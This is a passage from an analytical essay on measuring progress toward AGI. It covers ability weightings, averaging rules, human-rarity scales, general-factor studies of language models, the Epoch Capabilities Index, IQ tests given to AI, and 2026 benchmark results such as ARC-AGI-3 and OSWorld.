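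Two other weightings show how much this matters. The first, for someone who cares mainly about academic work, gives 20 per cent each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and divides the remaining 20 per cent among the other six abilities. The second, for someone who wants an assistant that remembers what it has learned, gives 20 per cent to each of the three kinds of memory and divides the remaining 40 per cent among the other seven.

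| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 27 | 57 |
| Academic | 39 | 79 |
| Memory | 24 | 44 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI under the published weighting, nearly four-fifths of the way under the academic one, and less than halfway under the memory one. Even if every ability counts for between 5 and 20 per cent of the total, GPT-5's score can range from 41 to about 76.

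Saying "halfway" also assumes that the percentages are an interval scale, so that the step from 50 to 60 is as large as the step from 90 to 100. The points don't guarantee this. Calculus and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think) are each worth two points, but nobody has shown that they are equal amounts of intelligence.

The rule for combining scores makes an even bigger difference. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90 per cent for speed and zero for memory storage still gets nine points towards general intelligence from those two abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole ability profile along with the total.

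*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with averages that make it harder for strengths to offset weaknesses. It starts from a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than in the table above.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average over a range of rules | 7 | 24 |

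The 16 per cent depends on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but there is no way to tell from the tests which number is right. With ten abilities, a number a thousand times larger would double GPT-5's score, and one a thousand times smaller would halve it.

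Fourati prefers the last row, which averages the results of all the rules from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean. But this range is also a choice, and starting it at the geometric mean would raise GPT-5's score from 24 to about 46.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. In support of his measure, Fourati notes that the 24 per cent it gives GPT-5 is closer to these results than the arithmetic mean of 58 per cent is. This is weak support, because a single puzzle test isn't an independent measure of overall ability. Someone who preferred the arithmetic mean could look for a test on which GPT-5 scored close to 58 per cent. Fourati accepts that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence.

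A score of 100 per cent in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues avoids these problems. A system gets that score only if it has full marks for everything, and then every weighting and every one of Fourati's averages gives the same result. The framework's definition of AGI therefore needs a list of tasks and a pass mark for each, but no weights. Weights are needed only to measure how close a lower-scoring system is to AGI.

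However, a system gets no extra credit for exceeding the pass marks. GPT-5 can read far faster than any person, but it still gets only the single point for reading speed. On these marks, a person with full scores beats GPT-5 under any weighting, partly because the scoring ignores everything GPT-5 does better.

### Units taken from the human population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, offer a way to give different abilities comparable units without such a ceiling. They ask how rare it is for a person to succeed at a task. If one person in ten worldwide can do it, the task is at level 1. If one in a hundred can, it is at level 2, and if one in a thousand can, it is at level 3. In general, the level is

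*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the world's population who would succeed and *B* is the base, which is 10 in this example.

The method covers 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, including attention, comprehension and spatial reasoning. A language model uses written guidelines to rate how much of each a test question demands. Romero and colleagues then compare these ratings with how often people answer the questions correctly, using data from school tests, public reasoning tests and a large British health study.

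These people don't represent the world, so the researchers ask language models to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by giving the models one group's results and asking for those of the whole sample. On one set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The models seem to have made things worse on that test, since their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, compared with about 0.83 for the groups' unadjusted results.

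The comparison with people also showed that the spacing between the original levels differed from one ability to another. The best-fitting base was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. With these bases, about one person in 130 would succeed at level 3 for knowledge, but only about one in 33,000 at level 3 for volume. An AI at level 3 for both would therefore be far more exceptional, relative to people, in volume than in knowledge.

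For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so questions the guidelines rated harder were only slightly harder for people. Those levels can't yet serve as units. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some levels and writing harder questions for the top of the scale.

If better data fixed these faults, we could say that a system had a level of knowledge found in one person in a thousand and a level of attention found in one in ten. This would be progress, because it would compare the system's strengths and weaknesses without combining them into a total. Romero and colleagues report that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

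The method measures all 18 abilities in a common unit, but it doesn't specify how much each should count toward an overall score. Similarly, we can measure both gold and water in kilograms, but that doesn't establish how much water a kilogram of gold is worth. Suppose one system performs at the one-in-a-thousand level (3) in knowledge and the one-in-ten level (1) in attention, and another does the reverse. If the two abilities count equally, both systems score 4, but any unequal weighting puts one ahead.

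We can't set the weights by rarity either. Few people can recite thousands of digits of pi and nearly everyone can recognize a friend's face, but this doesn't make reciting digits a bigger part of intelligence. We could instead estimate weights from how AI systems' scores vary, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, but those weights would describe only the systems and tests in the sample.

### Choices as value judgements

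Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for neutral weights at all. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that people use it both to describe and to evaluate. Calling behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is good or worth having. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore decide which abilities are worth having, even if they think they are only settling a technical question.

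Proposed definitions and tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover different abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. The technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and co-author Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, and a household robot might do the opposite.

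Even people who want only a shared vocabulary make arbitrary choices. A group led by Meredith Ringel Morris set out to give researchers a common language for comparing models, but it also argued that the tests should include things people value besides money, and it left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this exclusion unexplained, since physical tasks are no harder to test.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. It cites the measure as an example of "Presuming Value-Neutrality", which means treating a goal as purely technical when it involves political, social or ethical judgements.

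The criticism fits the economic definitions better than universal intelligence. The mathematics doesn't determine which universal machine to use, but choosing one isn't obviously a political act. The choice becomes a value judgement when someone uses the resulting score to decide which AI to build or whom it should replace, because the machine determines which skills count most towards the score.

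Value judgements also needn't be arbitrary. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider them a flaw, and want researchers to state them openly and let more people take part in making them. They give health as another example of a thick concept. Doctors can't say exactly how much good eyesight is worth compared with strong knees, but they can say that a marathon runner is healthier than a patient in intensive care, and people with very different values would agree. But if those people disagreed about two other patients because of their values, better medical tests wouldn't settle who was right.

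### Rankings that survive reasonable weightings

The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness, suggested by the comparison with health, is that a ranking isn't arbitrary if every reasonable weighting produces it, even if nobody can say which weighting is correct.

In the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities and in all 47 narrower categories that make them up. So no set of positive weights puts GPT-4 ahead, but GPT-5's lead varies from 20 points on the memory weighting to 40 on the academic one. None of Fourati's averages puts GPT-4 ahead either, though the harmonic mean gives both models zero. Adding the six missing physical abilities wouldn't change the order if both models scored zero on them.

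A ranking can also hold across a range of weights when each system is better at something. Suppose a model matches GPT-5 except that it scores 50 per cent for memory storage instead of 0 and 90 per cent for mathematics instead of 100, and that each ability counts for between 5 and 20 per cent of the overall score. The new model compares worst with GPT-5 when memory storage has the lowest weight and mathematics the highest. It then gains 2.5 points and loses 2, so it still beats GPT-5. If it scored 80 per cent for mathematics, it would lose 4 points in that case, and the order would depend on the weights.

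The limits of 5 and 20 per cent are also a choice, but it is easier to agree on limits than on exact weights. The academic and the person who wants an assistant with a good memory disagree about how much memory matters, but both could accept that it matters at least a little and isn't everything. They would then agree on every ranking that holds for every weight within those limits, and could leave the other pairs of systems unranked.

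How many pairs of systems they can rank depends on how much disagreement about weights they allow. If they allow every positive weighting, they can rank two systems only when one dominates the other. If they allow a narrower range, they can rank more pairs. A single scale must rank every pair, so to build one they would generally have to settle on one exact weighting, and they have no shared reason to prefer the academic's to the other person's.

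## Whether abilities rise together in AI systems

The choice of weights matters less if abilities rise and fall together, because a single score for each system then loses little information. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for over a century, and in the past few years researchers have looked for it in language models.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests that seem to have little in common. He suggested that a single general intelligence, *g*, was behind this. The pattern itself has held up well. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (At a correlation of 0, one score is no guide to the other, and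 at 1 the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.)

Factor analysis turns such correlations into a general factor. It looks for one hidden quantity that accounts for as much as possible of the correlations between every pair of tests. Each test gets a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden quantity. If two tests share nothing except the factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a mental rotation test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that is associated with the factor, which is 64 per cent for the vocabulary test and 36 per cent for the rotation test, or 50 per cent on average.

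Even in people, the general factor usually accounts for only 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in test scores, so a single number leaves out at least half of it.

Some researchers use a simpler method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers. It usually gives higher percentages for the same data, because it doesn't separate what the tests share from what is peculiar to each. If every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, factor analysis gives a share of *r*, while the first principal component has a share of

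(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first component in a principal component analysis explains 60 per cent of the variance in scores for five tests and 55 per cent for ten. The single common factor in a factor analysis explains 50 per cent in both cases. Studies of AI use both methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the evidence for *g* before applying the idea to AI. Test batteries that different psychologists designed to measure different abilities give general factors that correlate above 0.95. *g* also predicts people's health and how well they do at school and work.

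Howard Gardner, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on, objects to treating intelligence as a single, largely inherited capacity by which psychologists can rank people. He proposed seven separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical and interpersonal, and has since added one for understanding nature. People write to him almost every week to nominate others, such as humour or cookery. *Who Owns Intelligence?* (Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura, 2024) explains that a candidate has to meet eight criteria, such as having a basis in the brain and being visible across cultures.

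But separate abilities can still correlate. The heart and lungs are different organs, yet people who train for marathons tend to have both a strong heart and strong lungs. Gardner could be right about how many faculties people have even if Spearman was right that their test scores correlate. Gardner's objection does count against treating a general factor as proof of a single capacity.

### One pattern, several possible causes

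Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how a general factor could appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of the 500 processes each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, close to the human figure. Factor analysis of ten such tests would find a strong general factor, even though only about one of the 1,000 processes would be used in all ten.

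Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow a maths lesson. Abilities that were unrelated at the start could be strongly correlated by adulthood.

Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of test performance, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. On Thomson's account and on mutualism, only psychometric *g* exists. It is like a price index, which summarizes changes in the prices of bread and fuel without causing them.

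We can summarize people's test scores without knowing why their abilities rise together, but the cause matters a great deal when we consider a new kind of mind. A machine might not use overlapping processes, or might not develop in a way that lets one skill improve another. In either case, we couldn't assume that its abilities would rise together as ours do.

Researchers have also reported general factors in other species. Ilić and Gignac cite studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one of mice. Whether a single capacity explains these results is as disputed as it is for people. Such a study compares only members of the same species, so it might show that a dog that is good at one task tends to be good at others, but it can't show whether dogs rank above deer. Comparisons across species seem to fit a single ranking less well. Gardner and colleagues note that, in the laboratory,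 chimpanzees have shown better short-term memory for numbers than people.

### General factors in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found three factors in models' results on a collection of tasks called HELM. These were comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the study covered 29 models and that comprehension, the largest factor, accounted for 33 per cent of the variation that the tasks had in common. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three tended to rise together, but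 only about as much as human abilities do. However, models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found something closer to a single dimension in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They applied principal component analysis to a broad set of models and benchmarks, and a few components captured most of the variation. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they called general capability. The second corresponded to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

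Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. In the version published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024, they started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests of reasoning, general knowledge, reading and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation.

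That is well above the human figure, but partly because of the tests used. Some were nearly identical, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more. None of the 12 covered spatial ability, which a full human battery would include. The tests were also long, with a median of about 300 questions, and longer tests contain less random error, so their scores correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac checked the effect of length by looking only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Verbal tests for people, which are also alike, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. The difference between models and people looks real but smaller than in the headline numbers.

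*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor in newer data. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores, and every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76 on it.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these models' scores.

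The "fall" in his title is what he thinks happened next. On four of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released in the year from March 2023, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 on. By then, companies had begun to train models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that the general factor was splitting in two. As he says, four models are too few to establish this. When he added the models to a single growing sample, the first component's share stayed above 90 per cent.

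He also looks for specialization in the scores left over after removing the general factor. Across the five benchmarks, these leftover scores have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of different kinds of ability beneath the general one. But the average would be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even with no specialization. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so a model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, others have to be low.

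Among the residuals, competition mathematics correlates with graduate science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), while arithmetic and science have a strong negative correlation (−0.80). The skills may well form two groups, though these account for only a small part of the total variation.

### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a running score based on the idea of a general factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is designed to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmark. Old and new models often have no benchmark in common because benchmarks soon become too easy.

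The method gives each model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability does.

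In the published estimates, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31 per cent for GPT-4 and 79 per cent for GPT-5. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. That was enough because the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common if each shares one with a third model.

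The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

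Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It works quite well, accounting for about 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The index also predicts time horizons, a separate measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. It accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. This is better evidence than the fit to the benchmark scores, because the researchers fitted the index to those scores.

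An index of this kind could still give a low general score to a system that was superb in one field and poor elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate indexes for fields such as mathematics. It describes a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which means the model does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a general score of 160, but less well at other things.

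### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, limited to models with at least eight scores. The first component had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

Half is much less than Krakauer's 90 per cent. Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied, covering video, computer-aided design and games as well as exam questions, and a larger set of tests tends to give a lower share anyway. The estimate is also rougher than it looks, because Epoch AI filled in many missing scores from those of similar models.

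The second component was only borderline significant. It gave high weights to benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Ho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their own data, where Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken.

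Anthropic has put a lot of work into coding and computer use, so Epoch AI thinks Claude's pattern is probably deliberate. This bears on why abilities rise together, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, developers can improve results on every task by improving one underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

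Claude's skill at coding didn't make it exceptional at advanced mathematics, which is slight evidence that abilities rise together in AI systems only because developers train for each of them. Developers' spending on special training data for particular industries also suggests this, though Epoch AI acknowledges that training on one industry's tasks may help with others.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues may have come close with a picture version of Raven's matrices, a puzzle where the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on it had almost no correlation (0.09) with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. But they tested only ten models, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation.

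AI abilities may rise together only because of what companies choose to pay for. In that case, the general factor could weaken if companies started to specialize, and it wouldn't give a forecaster much reason to expect progress on a task that nobody was working on.

### Why scores rise together

Suppose a researcher tests children aged four to sixteen on vocabulary and on how far they can throw a ball. The two scores will correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation might nearly vanish.

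Samples of AI models have the same flaw. GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a 2025 model on almost any benchmark, so a sample that includes both will show strong correlations whatever the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes this limitation in its own results. The median correlation between models' rankings on two benchmarks was 0.73, falling only to 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Correlations might be weaker between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

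Krakauer tried to correct for the models' release dates, which alone accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. He subtracted a steady upward trend from the scores, leaving how far each model was above or below what its release date predicted. The first component's share then fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The same method would give 56 to 60 per cent for five human tests with the usual correlations. So even after the correction, abilities seem to be more strongly correlated in language models than in people.

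Release date is only part of what models have in common, however. Companies release small models in the same month as large ones, and the large ones tend to be better at most things. Among the models studied by Ilić and Gignac, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains from size were largest among the smaller models. Ruan and his co-authors found that, within a family of models, the main components rose in step with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Nearly all these models also share the same basic design, and their developers train them on overlapping text from the internet.

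The correlations still hold. A forecaster who expects companies to keep building larger versions of the same kind of system can reasonably expect the scores to keep rising together. Applying the general factor to a system with a different design or training would be much riskier.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Developers also work to improve their results on the widely used ones.

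A correlation needs scores that vary, so a test that every model passes or every model fails adds nothing to the analysis. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight models all had perfect scores on the same 50-question knowledge test, so their scores on it can't correlate with anything. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a sample scored zero, factor analysis couldn't detect this weakness. The general factor therefore leaves out weaknesses that all AI systems share, however serious they are.

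### Rising together without resembling people

A general factor among AI models shows that models that do better on one task tend to do better on most others, but not that any of them has a human pattern of abilities. These made-up marks out of 100 illustrate the difference.

| | Arithmetic | Essay writing | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 30 |
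| Model C | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Ann | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Cleo | 60 | 70 | 100 |

Among the models, and separately among the people, every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation. But every model is best at arithmetic and worst at picture puzzles, while the reverse is true of every person. The models could keep gaining 20 marks at a time without ever having a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

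This happens because a correlation between two tests measures only whether models that score above the group's average on one also tend to score above average on the other. If every model scored 10 marks lower on picture puzzles, their profiles would look even less human, but every correlation would stay the same.

A strong general factor can justify ranking AI models on one scale, but it doesn't show where a person belongs on that scale. Here, Model C dominates Model B, which dominates Model A, so the models have a clear order. Model C and Ben both have a total of 200, but Model C is ahead on two tests and far behind on the third, so their order depends on the weights.

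Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use on people: Raven's matrices, a task of searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice, and a card-sorting task in which the test-taker has to work out the rule and notice when it changes. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, so models that did better on the benchmarks usually did better on these tests too.

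The researchers also compared which parts of the tests were hard for each model and for people. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, had patterns of difficulty that matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's. The other eight models' patterns were either unrelated to people's or negatively related, meaning that the models did relatively well where people struggled. Only 11 people took the box and card tests, so the human pattern is uncertain. The two exceptions were also the strongest models, so models might become more like people on these tests as they improve.

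### IQ tests given to AI

An IQ score gives a person's position among other people. The average is 100, and a score of 130 is higher than about 98 per cent of the population. Language models can already score above 100, but their scores may not mean the same thing.

Suppose a tester learns from the made-up marks for Ann, Ben and Cleo that people score 40 marks more on picture puzzles than on arithmetic. Model B gets 60 for arithmetic, so the tester expects it to get 100 for picture puzzles, but it gets 30. The arithmetic test measured arithmetic correctly in both people and models, but the tester wrongly assumed that the two abilities would be related in the model as they are in people.

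Real IQ tests contain several kinds of question, not just arithmetic. But psychologists mostly care about IQ because it predicts things that aren't on the test, such as job performance. Those predictions come from research on people, so they don't carry over to a model with the same score.

Even the score may depend on how the tester presents the questions. On the text version of Raven's matrices used by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPT-5 got 54 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, against 43 per cent for a group of nine people. People average 81 per cent on the picture version, whereas models generally do worse with pictures than with text. A tester would conclude from the text version alone that GPT-5 was better than most people at abstract reasoning, but might conclude the opposite from the picture version.

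Another problem is that developers can train models on material very like the tests, as Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics*. Psychologists have long known that coaching can raise a person's test score without making them more intelligent.

*The Catastrophic Paradox* goes further and claims as a theorem that the general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*. It attributes the models' factor to their design, to how they split up text, to their sensitivity to wording and to correlations in the training data. The claim that the two factors have nothing in common seems too strong. People wrote most of the training data, so the models may well have learned some of the ways in which human knowledge and skills go together.

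Researchers could find out what an IQ test measures in AI by giving it to many models and checking what else the scores predict, much as Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons. If the scores predicted how well a model did other work, the test would be a useful measure for AI. But a score of 130 would have to be interpreted using other models' results, because the human interpretation would still apply only to people.

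## How AI's strengths and weaknesses compare with human ones

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that AI will become broadly capable without ever having a roughly human mix of abilities. They also expect people to remain better than AI at some things for as long as AI's design differs from ours. The first prediction could hold even if the second fails, since AI could overtake people at every skill but at very different times.

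To check these predictions, we need results from AI and people on the same tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, gives scores for mathematics and computer use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with human players on simple games. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel describe a test they designed of expert work.

The other November results are second-hand. They come from a post by the blogger thezvi (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*), a TecAdmin round-up of companies' own claims (*November 2026 AI Models*, 2026), and a PYMNTS news item (*Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

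| Task | System, 2026 | Score | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra, September | 97.6% | Not given | OpenAI |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3), standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | Can solve every game | thezvi |
| The same games, OpenAI's set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 100% | Can solve every game | thezvi |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0), partial credit | GPT-6 Astra, September | 72.6% | Not given | OpenAI |
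| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | Claude Fable 5.2, November | 89.3% | Not given | TecAdmin |
| Expert work in 11 fields (GDPx) | Best model, early November | 12% | Not given | Kan and colleagues |
| Robotics (Ember-0) | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 41% | Not given | thezvi |
| Sorting parts in a car factory | Gemini Robotics 2.5, November | 96% | Not given | PYMNTS |

We have human results only for the games. For the other tasks, we have to guess how well people would do, and these guesses are much more reliable for some than for others.

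### Research mathematics and simple games

Most people couldn't start on the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a score of 97.6 per cent is far above what an ordinary person would get. It's less clear how mathematicians would do, since that would depend on their specialism and how long they had.

For over a decade, the best result on closely spaced prime numbers was a proof that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI says the model Astra then helped lower it to 186. By that account, the model contributed something to the problem that no person had managed, though it is unclear how much of the work it did.

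Two months earlier, an older OpenAI model had shown uneven abilities. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet it scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game.

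In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how Sol could train another AI by itself but fail at games most people could beat. Sol was far better than nearly everyone at the first task and far worse at the second, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

Some of the weakness came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off, and reported that the scores tripled.

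ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning and summarized long sessions.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points above its best Standard score of 62.7. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as many reports did, because the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 with 7.8, which is still a gain of about 55 points in about two months.

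The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down. ARC Prize accepts that both kinds of test are useful, but it considers deciding what to remember part of the task, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which provides all the information the games require.

The gap between the harnesses suggests that Astra was good at working out the games but poor at choosing what to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a related weakness in GPT-5's long-term memory. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in November, which was some improvement but much less than the jump from Sol to Astra.

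The scores themselves are easy to misread, because 62.7 per cent doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7 per cent of the games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at the launch in March was

(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. The human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 20 actions and an AI took 30, the AI scored (20/30)², or 44 per cent. Most of the ten players would also have scored below 100 per cent by this formula, since most were slower than the second-best. A score of 62.7 per cent therefore doesn't show that a model is worse than a typical person.

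For a more direct comparison, ARC Prize used the median number of actions among people who finished each level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This was a fairly demanding standard because the median leaves out people who gave up. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more trial and error than people even when it succeeded, but found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

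### Offices, factories and pictures

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model can use a computer. OpenAI's score of 72.6 per cent covers only the tasks that don't need internet access, and it includes partial credit. A model could get the same score by doing about 73 per cent of every task and finishing none. Since every finished task earns full credit, OpenAI's model finished at most 72.6 per cent of the tasks, and possibly far fewer.

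The difference matters when comparing the model with an office worker. A worker who fills in three-quarters of every form hasn't done three-quarters of the job if someone else has to find and fix what's missing. We can't use Claude Fable 5.2's 89.3 per cent to measure how much the gap has closed since September, because the figure comes from Anthropic's own table and a newer version of the test.

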